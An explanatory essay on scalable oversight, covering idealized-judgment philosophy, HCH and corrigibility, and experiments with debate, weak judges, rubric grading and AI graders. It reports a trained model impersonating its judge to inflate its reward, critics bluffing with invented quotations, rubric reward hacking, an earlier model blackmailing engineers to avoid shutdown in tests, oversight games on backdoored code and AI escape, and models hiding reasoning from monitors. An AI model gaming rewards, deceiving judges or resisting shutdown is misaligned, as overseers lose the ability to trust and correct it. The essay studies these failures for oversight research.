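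Rosati doesn't think a person's informed self must be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as their actual self. People can respect the informed self's reactions if it addresses the concerns that made them want a better-informed opinion. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals as part of what motivates them. On this view, a blunt person who would like to be kinder has a reason of their own to listen to an empathetic adviser.

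Yudkowsky's formula gives similar weight to ideals. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. But this conclusion requires someone to decide which of Fred's attitudes is the ideal and which is the flaw.

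*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) suggests a condition on the adviser's recommendations. Suppose the informed self converts to a religion, which the evidence allows but doesn't require, and wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person may have no good reason to agree. Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able, in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person. If the person can't understand the justification, it is enough that someone they have good reason to trust could. Shemmer argues that even with this condition, Railton's account doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being. The condition is still a useful test for AI feedback.

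For the long contract, a lawyer the clients trust can follow the AI's argument for them. If only another AI can understand why the four-line clause is dangerous, the clients need a good reason to trust that AI, and oversight was supposed to give them one.

### Many short thoughts and one long one

Extra deliberation starts from what a person already knows and values, so it might seem to avoid these problems. Writers often describe HCH as equivalent to a person thinking for a very long time, but one critic asked where this idea came from and saw no reason to expect the two to be at all similar.

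A defender gave the example of choosing a home. Suppose you are considering 200 cities with 30 neighborhoods each, and care about 20 features of a neighborhood, such as safety and price. You could make all 120,000 checks yourself in 60 working years, at an hour each. Or 120,000 copies of you could each make one check. Other copies could combine the results for each neighborhood, then compare neighborhoods in pairs until one was left.

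This would work well if you already knew what you wanted in a home. But someone who spent years exploring cities might discover that they cared more about quiet and less about restaurants than they had thought. A copy who spends an hour looking up crime rates has little chance to change in this way. The tree might therefore stay closer to your present wishes but miss something you would have been glad to learn about yourself.

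Christiano replied to the critic that HCH would resemble a person thinking for a long time "if all goes well", and that nobody knows whether it will. He also found it unclear what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years. He thought nobody could take for granted that HCH, or someone who really lived that long, would still have good intentions, though people tend to assume that the person would.

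Another defender said that the comparison didn't have to be literally true, and that the argument for safety depends on something more like the claim that a large team of non-experts can be as capable as one expert. The critic found this more reasonable. But that claim is about ability, and a capable team may give an answer that no member would have reached alone. If HCH doesn't reproduce one person's long reflection, its defenders need another reason to treat its verdict as that person's own.

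### When reflection goes wrong

Even a person who could reflect for thousands of years might reach conclusions that their earlier self would have good reason to reject. One participant in a discussion of AI safety thought that reflection was the dangerous part of human judgment and that instinct kept it in check. Someone might reason their way to a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of people, but still feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

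Another participant answered that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and may not help outside them. For example, a computer game might accidentally evolve creatures that seem conscious. The player may not be able to judge by instinct whether turning off the game would be wrong, and leaving it on forever could use resources that might do more good elsewhere. The participant suggested using reflection and instinct to check each other.

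More information doesn't settle every such disagreement. A novel with no false statements could turn most of its generous readers into egoists. A generous person who learns this before reading it might call the effect brainwashing, then call it insight afterwards. The result of idealizing someone's judgment may therefore depend on whether the process includes reading the novel, and on the order of reading if there are several such books.

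One proposal for reducing these dangers is to have AIs learn from idealized people who live in a safe, familiar environment and meet new experiences only when they are ready. A skeptic replied that sheltered people might know less about a difficult situation than those in it. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for instance, considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself.

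Christiano answered that an idealized person could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views. But he accepted that idealization could distort judgment in other ways. An idealized person might suspect that they were in a simulation and behave differently. If they were selfish, they might also try to benefit themselves instead of the actual person they were supposed to represent.

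Shemmer raises a similar problem for Railton's adviser. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show that doing so is good for the neighbor. Similarly, an informed self might want the actual person to do things that suit only the informed self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent doesn't help define what is good for the actual person, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for that person.

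### Keeping people in control

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to know what people would want after long reflection. Christiano accepted in 2016 that even a very intelligent AI might be unable to learn a person's values from one day of contact. Learning them might require neuroscience or giving the person much longer to think. His fallback was an AI that avoids disasters and keeps people in control until it can learn the rest.

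Such an AI would have only a rough idea of what people consider terrible, so it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing something terrible in the short term. But the approach has a clear advantage over extrapolated volition. If people stay in control, they can reflect for themselves and change their minds along the way, and nobody has to calculate the result in advance.

It still matters which people stay in control. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it helps people to correct it and remain in charge. Christiano expected someone like a Google engineer to train the AI and someone like a visitor to Google's website to use it. The engineer would train the AI to serve the visitor, but the engineer's motives are imperfect, so the AI would probably serve the visitor imperfectly. Another participant pointed out that the AI should also refuse some of the visitor's requests, such as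 a request for instructions on hacking into a bank. The visitor would therefore control the AI only as far as the company allowed.

The fallback also depends on the AI's ability to judge whether people are really in control. In 2020 a reader asked Christiano whether a corrigible AI would still face the problem of inaccessible information, which a model may have but can't be reliably trained to report. Christiano agreed that it would, because to help people even in the short term, the AI has to act on what they would want if they thought about it, and that depends on how good their situation actually is. He considered that judgment inaccessible, but said he had not become more pessimistic about amplification overall.

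For example, people may not realize that a reputation, a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop will be valuable later. An AI with harmful goals might realize this and take the resource for itself. If the AI that serves people doesn't notice, or can't connect the resource to what they want, Christiano counts that as a failure to build an aligned AI that can compete.

The clients could also tell the AI only to keep their options open, so that they would no longer have to decide how much they mind a lawsuit. But suppose the four-line clause would gradually make them dependent on a single supplier, and the AI could recognize this only from a pattern that no lawyer understands. The clients would then have to rely on the AI to warn them, and they could not tell from its answers whether it was honest.

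## Experiments that limit the judge's time, knowledge or skill

Nobody can directly measure how well people oversee an AI whose answers rely on knowledge no person has, because nobody could check their verdicts. Researchers instead create a smaller gap between the judge and the AI by giving the judge too little time, withholding a text, or choosing a judge with less knowledge or skill than the AI. They then compare the judge's verdicts with answers they already have.

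### Between laypeople and experts

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, using a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier and called "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and debunked claims. Doctors would then grade the advice.

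Bowman and colleagues used answer keys in place of experts, and their participants could only chat with the model. Their two tasks match the two reasons people can't reproduce an AI's verdict, too little time and too little knowledge. In the first, participants had five minutes to answer a question from the QuALITY dataset on a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Unhurried readers answer 93.5% of these questions correctly. The second used exam questions from the MMLU dataset, many of which require specialist knowledge that someone who had never studied the subject couldn't work out by thinking for longer.

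Four participants per task answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it:

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model helped with both tasks, but participants were better at judging how reliable their answers were when they had lacked only time. With the model's help, their average confidence rose from 38% to 75% on the timed stories, close to their accuracy, and from 54% to 80% on the exam questions, which was too high. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exams.

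A likely reason is that participants could check the model's claims against the story. They asked the model for a supporting quotation, or searched the text for a distinctive word it had mentioned, such as "Jupiter". On the exam questions, they could only ask the model the same thing in several ways and look for contradictions. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task but excluded one from each. The two excluded people scored 84% and 89% without help. One seemed unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, so the tasks didn't limit them as intended. With only four people left per task, the difference in confidence is only suggestive. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not.

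### Half an hour with a search engine

The people who answered exam questions alone couldn't use the web, so a quick search might have supplied some of the knowledge they lacked. In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested people on GPQA, a harder set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes on average per question and got 34% right. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect.

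Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

By this estimate, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

This is good evidence that half an hour of searching can't replace years of training. It doesn't show that no human could find the answers, because the non-experts might have found them after studying the subject for several years. A developer could also hire a chemist, so the obstacle is mostly cost for a company with a budget.

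When GPQA appeared, the best model scored 39%, between the non-experts and the experts, so the questions suited a sandwiching experiment. They stopped being suitable once the leading models overtook the experts, which happened within roughly a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

### Hiding a text or choosing a weaker judge

Many debate experiments hide a text from the judge. Two debaters read a story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quote. In early experiments, one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) later got better results with skilled human debaters, as did Khan and colleagues (2024) with language models.

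A judge who can't see the story lacks evidence that a debater can supply by quoting the right sentence. The lawyer who hasn't read all of the long contract is in a similar position. A weaker judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to work out the answer. Quotations won't help this judge much without an argument the judge can follow.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text about the question. In the other six, the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPQA appeared in both forms, and its hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

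Debate gave better results than "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it. But the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. A harder test is to compare debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and the weakest and strongest judges did better alone.

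With the article hidden, a judge answering alone often has little information, so almost any relevant quotation helps. A tool also showed the judge whether each quoted passage came from the article, which prevented debaters from inventing evidence. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan's experiments these quotations seem to have helped more than the arguments did, and judges did even better with the quotations alone. In the 2024 experiments, judges did best when they were given the article.

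When no information is hidden from the judge, the result depends on how well the judge reasons. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The theorems about debate assume that the judge can decide the last small step correctly, which this judge could not do on those questions.

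Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave weak judges a harder version of this task. They collected 620 cases, from GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, in which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, which is about chance, and 57.0% of the time when they read each model's argument separately.

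Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. But the judges contributed very little, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and a judge then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. A judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, so the method combines the knowledge of two honest models but wouldn't help a judge expose a dishonest one.

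### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. A strong model proposes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require finding the rule that changes one grid of colours into another.

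Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for recognizing correct solutions and a score for recognizing incorrect ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because the judge identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself (no critic, critic) |
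|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution instead of only summarizing what the debaters wrote. Debate helped three pairs substantially, though the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairs showed no significant gain.

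Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge who checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that failed, the critics were only about as good as the judges at recognizing mistakes, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critic to listen to.

The judge's ability to solve the problems alone did not predict whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained as much from debate as a judge that solved almost two-thirds of its programming problems. A critic could point out a grid that the proposed rule didn't fit, and the judge could check that grid even if it couldn't find the correct rule.

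Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Longer arguments added almost nothing, since judges in these pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without the rebuttals.

With only five pairs, the explanation is still a hypothesis. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. Neither condition held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough.

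### Training against a limited judge

In the experiments so far, the debaters had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave them that chance in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge's verdicts as its reward.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its answers that appeared to come from the judge, such as a remark that the solution was convincing. Almost a third of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the absent critic about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

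When the model trained alongside a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In earlier trials, the critic won almost every time by writing very long critiques that persuaded the judge.

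The researchers then limited the judge's effort by turning off its private reasoning and telling it to answer in fewer than fifty words, which is roughly like giving a person too little time. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. The solver's final accuracy was then almost as high as with an unrestricted judge and a single critique, so the extra argument made up for some of the thinking the judge could no longer do.

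A lack of skill may be harder to make up for. In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too inconsistent.

### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the overseen AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo scores, a rating system from chess, to measure ability. Their general scores come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If one model is d points behind another, the chance that its answer wins is:

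1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

At a gap of 400 points, people should prefer the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time.

The researchers had models play four games against each other, with one side acting as the overseer. They worked out how skill at each game changes with general ability, then used the results to estimate the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
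|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher estimate than the other games, but a judge who chose a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. At larger gaps the estimates fall further, and the one for debate approaches 50%.

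These estimates already assume that oversight is split into easier steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Five steps with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed only about 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

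The numbers are rough because they depend on lines fitted to the results of simplified games and on the assumption that the steps don't affect one another. The stronger models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the malicious code was often obvious to people. A general score also combines knowledge with reasoning ability, so the estimates don't show which of the two the overseers lacked.

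### People as judges

Language models are cheap to use as judges, but people may respond to debate differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject.

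When each person judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

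The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. With no false belief to overcome, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other AI judges showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge new information. The AI judges probably already knew many of the facts from training, while most of the people did not. If so, the people were like the judges in earlier experiments who couldn't see the article.

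These people improved after only a few minutes of reading, so the knowledge they lacked was much easier to convey than the knowledge behind a GPQA answer. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each subject check them.

Some of the AI judges discussed the debates in groups before giving a final verdict. In groups of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In groups of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. This fits the worry that the copies in HCH would share the same mistakes, although the mixed groups also had different instructions about what kind of person to imitate.

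### Answers that somebody already has

All these experiments need a reliable answer key. It came from people who had read the story or studied the subject, or from tests of whether a program worked. When a judge lacked knowledge, someone else had it or could easily check the result.

Questions that have an answer key also tend to be ones that people know how to explain. The experts who wrote GPQA could explain why each answer was correct, so an honest debater could in principle give the judge the same explanation. For the four-line clause, there may be no explanation that any lawyer could follow, so a method could succeed on every GPQA question and still fail on the clause.

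The experiment in which grandmasters took lessons from AlphaZero came closer to testing knowledge that no person had. But the researchers used AlphaZero's own moves as the answer key, so they could measure whether the players had learned from AlphaZero, not whether anyone would have noticed if it was wrong.

*UQ* (2025) tested models on questions nobody had answered. AI checkers screened answers from other models, and people then tried to verify those that passed. Answers to 144 questions passed. People could check 91 of them, and most were wrong. On the hardest questions, the checkers approved four answers. Experts checked three, and none was correct. This is a realistic test of AI feedback, although it used models from 2025. The other 53 answers had no human verdict, and some may have required knowledge that nobody has.

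Researchers could check the accuracy of an AI's verdicts on some questions by waiting for the answer. For example, they could ask lawyers to judge a thousand clauses today, with and without an AI's help, and compare the verdicts with the lawsuits of the next ten years. In mathematics, they could use a proof checker, which can already certify results that no person yet understands. But a court record doesn't show whether the clients would have accepted the lawsuit in return for a better price, and none of the experiments in this section tested whether a judge would notice that an AI had pursued the wrong goal while getting the facts right.

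## Which kind of AI feedback is in use today

Most AI feedback that companies have described publicly is cost-limited. An AI compares two answers, grades an essay or finds a bug, which a person could also do, but more slowly and at a much higher price. This is partly because developers usually test an AI judge by how often it agrees with people, so they use it mainly where people have verdicts to compare. Some of the verdicts could still be knowledge-limited, but they would be hard to notice, because a correct verdict that people can't reach counts as a mistake when developers measure agreement.

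### Preferences based on written principles

In the original version of Constitutional AI, the AI saw two answers to a harmful request and picked the one that better fitted a written principle. Bai and colleagues first checked whether models could judge answers accurately. On 221 pairs that Anthropic researchers had ranked, models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. People had therefore already judged every pair in the test.

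At Lambert's estimated 2026 prices, 10,000 human preference labels would cost at least $10,000, and the same number of AI labels would cost less than $100. Bai and colleagues also saw an advantage for human oversight, because people can read ten principles and object to one of them but cannot read tens of thousands of labels and summarize what a model would learn from them.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a detailed constitution that explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Claude uses it to produce training data for later versions of itself, including rankings of possible answers. Explanations may help a model handle cases that no rule anticipated, but they also make its rankings harder to check. People will probably agree on whether an answer explains how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, but they may disagree about whether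 it shows good judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can be easier to predict and test, and keeps some for the most dangerous behavior.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of such feedback, which was meant to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. An earlier version had sometimes done this in fictional tests. Claude wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, then compared each one with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. A model trained on the rewritten advice misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

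This dataset contained about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 2.25 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute could finish it in 150 hours, which would cost $7,500 at $50 an hour. People could therefore check all of this advice, though rewriting it themselves would take much longer.

Kutasov and colleagues also got poor results from one AI judge, Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers in RLHF. They used it to select examples of good behavior for training, but this worked worse than asking a language model whether Claude had avoided the unethical option, and even that reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They believe the preference model was poor at judging what Claude should do in these situations. Blackmail is easy for people to recognize, so the researchers could see that the training had failed and try something else.

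### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question, each worth a certain number of points. An AI decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the points it earns:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for grading answers to a question about chest pain, with three criteria: 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for listing other symptoms to watch for, and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, and describes models trained on criteria written by experts.

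The experts write the criteria once, and the AI applies them many times. In an example from *Autorubric* (2026), a small model trained for 50 steps, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question. The AI judge graded all 12,800 answers, using about seven criteria for each, for about $12. If a person took five minutes to grade each answer, the same work would take about 1,070 hours and cost $53,000.

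Experts can also be less directly involved. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used AI models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science. An expert could still read and correct such a rubric, but would have to notice what was missing as well as what was wrong.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained models with either a weak or a strong AI judge and checked the judges' decisions with a panel of three leading AI models. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit for a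 criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. An attentive person could catch many such mistakes, so the obstacle to having people do this checking is mostly cost.

Using a better judge did not fix the problem with the rubrics. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but the original model's when they judged the answers as a whole. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A person who checked only the individual criteria would have confirmed the high scores. To find the problem, they would have had to read the whole answer without the rubric.

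### Critics for code

A code critic reads a program and points out errors, such as a function that crashes when a list is empty. A programmer can run the function with an empty list and see the crash within a minute, though finding the bug without help might have taken an afternoon. To judge a whole change to a program, the programmer also needs to know what the change was supposed to do, how the surrounding code works and what the tests cover. Programmers can learn all of this, given time.

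The remaining human check is to run the code or read the lines the critic identified, and it may add less than one would hope. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. As with the judges in debate experiments, a person who can't tell good objections from bad ones may discard good ones.

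### How often AI graders agree with experts

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare work by people and AI models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. With nine comparisons per task, evaluating one model took at least 1,980 hours, or about a working year. OpenAI also trained an AI grader to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

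These figures don't mean that the AI was wrong a third of the time. Suppose that every comparison had one right answer and that graders' mistakes were independent. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p ≈ 0.82. By the same reasoning, the AI grader would be right about 75% of the time. A perfect grader would disagree with an expert in 18% of comparisons, and you couldn't tell from the score alone that the expert was wrong. If the experts tended to make the same mistakes, they would be less accurate than this estimate, and a grader that avoided those mistakes would get a lower score for doing so.

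Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the AI grader a full substitute for experts. They also left out tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The results therefore provide little evidence about verdicts like the one on the four-line clause.

Other studies found anything from close agreement between AI and human graders to almost none. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the members of their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), two groups of teaching assistants gave students' proofs the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but an AI matched them only 63% to 67% of the time. On one later part of the problem, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the AI 33% of the time. *Automated grading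 of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a trial with 191 students in which AI and human scores did not correlate significantly, and evaluations with structured rubrics in which they correlated highly.

The grading method explains part of this variation. In *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors and an AI scored essays. Agreement between the tutors and the AI was 0.88 with a detailed rubric and 0.76 without one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI and human scores matched best on a scale from 0 to 5. Some disagreements therefore come from the choice of scale rather than from what either grader knows.

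Legal work is especially hard to grade because a question may have several defensible answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI grading in law, finds that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to increase agreement between AI and human graders. But it argues that agreement alone isn't enough, and that a grader must also apply a stated standard and justify the result. An AI grader could give the long contract the same mark as a lawyer merely because both favored its length. According to the survey, AI judges tend to favor long answers and may obey instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

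### What a disagreement can mean

If a person and an AI disagree, the AI may be wrong. In the study of student proofs, the AI sometimes lowered a grade because the student's approach differed from the instructor's. A teaching assistant who recognized the approach as valid would be right to ignore the AI.

The person may also have been hurried or careless. When teaching assistants disagreed with each other, often one of them had missed an error. A second look would probably have resolved the disagreement.

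In other cases, both graders see the same facts but apply different standards. The AI often correctly found a mistake in a proof but graded it more harshly than the assistants did, probably because the rubric left room to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". The instructor could resolve this by defining the terms, but more time might not help.

Finally, the AI may know something that the person does not. None of these grading studies clearly shows such a case, and one would be hard to find in them because they treat the human grade as the standard.

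### Buying more expert time

A company could tell some of these explanations apart by buying much more expert time for a small sample. Suppose it randomly picks 100 questions on which its AI judge and its usual raters disagree. Three experts, who don't know the AI's verdict, each give their own verdict on every question after ten minutes, again after an hour and again after ten hours. This would take 3,000 hours and cost $150,000 at $50 an hour. Judging a million answers the same way would cost $1.5 billion, so the company could use the method to test its AI judge but not to replace it.

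The experts' verdicts could change in several ways. These figures are invented:

| Share siding with the AI after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 10 hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 90% | The raters were hurried |
| 20% | 8% | 2% | The AI is wrong |
| 20% | 35% | 36% | The experts lack something other than time |

If the AI is right, the long contract should produce the first pattern, as more and more lawyers find the definition that cancels the clients' right to leave. For the four-line clause, the lawyers might never change their answers. The company should also include some questions on which the AI and the raters agree, since both may have accepted the same confident but false answer.

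If the verdicts stop changing, the company can buy something else, such as a specialist's opinion, better records or an experiment. It could also show the experts the evidence that the AI used. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI assistance and found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, and that this problem was smaller when they saw only search results and quotations. The experts should therefore see the evidence without the verdict. A second group could see equally polished evidence for the opposite conclusion. If each group moved towards the conclusion its evidence supported, the company would have measured how persuasive the evidence was.

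This test follows from treating oversight as a matter of quantity, which means comparing the quality of methods' verdicts when they use the same resources. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data allow a rough comparison. A single human rating took about 2.4 minutes and was right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence took about 13 minutes and raised accuracy to 80.6%. The AI alone reached 87.7%.

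Using human time selectively gave the best results. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and the human work fell from about 419 hours to 61. Accuracy rose further to 91.3% when the people also saw evidence the AI had found, though the evidence stopped helping as they gained practice.

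The same data hint at how the verdicts might change if experts had more time. High-quality human raters produced the answer key, which marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, so whenever the AI and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed, one of them matched the key. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI matched it on about 136 more sentences than the majority did. Among the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, the majority matched it on about 30 more than the AI did. When the two disagreed, the better raters therefore tended to agree with the AI where it was confident and with the majority where it was unsure. But the better raters were different people, so they may have done better because of skill rather than time.

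### What more time would not reveal

Experts may settle on the wrong answer. A panel of physicists in 1880 could have discussed the aether for ten hours or ten years and become more certain that it existed. An AI that learned from their books would probably have agreed with them. So when experts move towards an AI's answer, this is good evidence for the answer only if they can point to what changed their minds, as a lawyer can point to a definition in the appendix.

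If the lawyers never change their minds about the four-line clause, the test can't distinguish an AI that has knowledge they lack from one that is wrong in a way they can't demonstrate. Waiting to see whether the clause leads to a lawsuit would show only whether the forecast was right, so the company would also have to ask some of the clients whether they mind the clause.

A random audit of a small sample can miss rare failures. Results for questions that experts can resolve in ten hours may not apply to questions that would take them ten years.

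The test also doesn't show why the AI gave its verdict. Reviewers could read the AI's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI both found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and the Russian business magazine Инк. An expert could spend ten hours confirming every step of an AI judge's written explanation and still not learn what decided the verdict.
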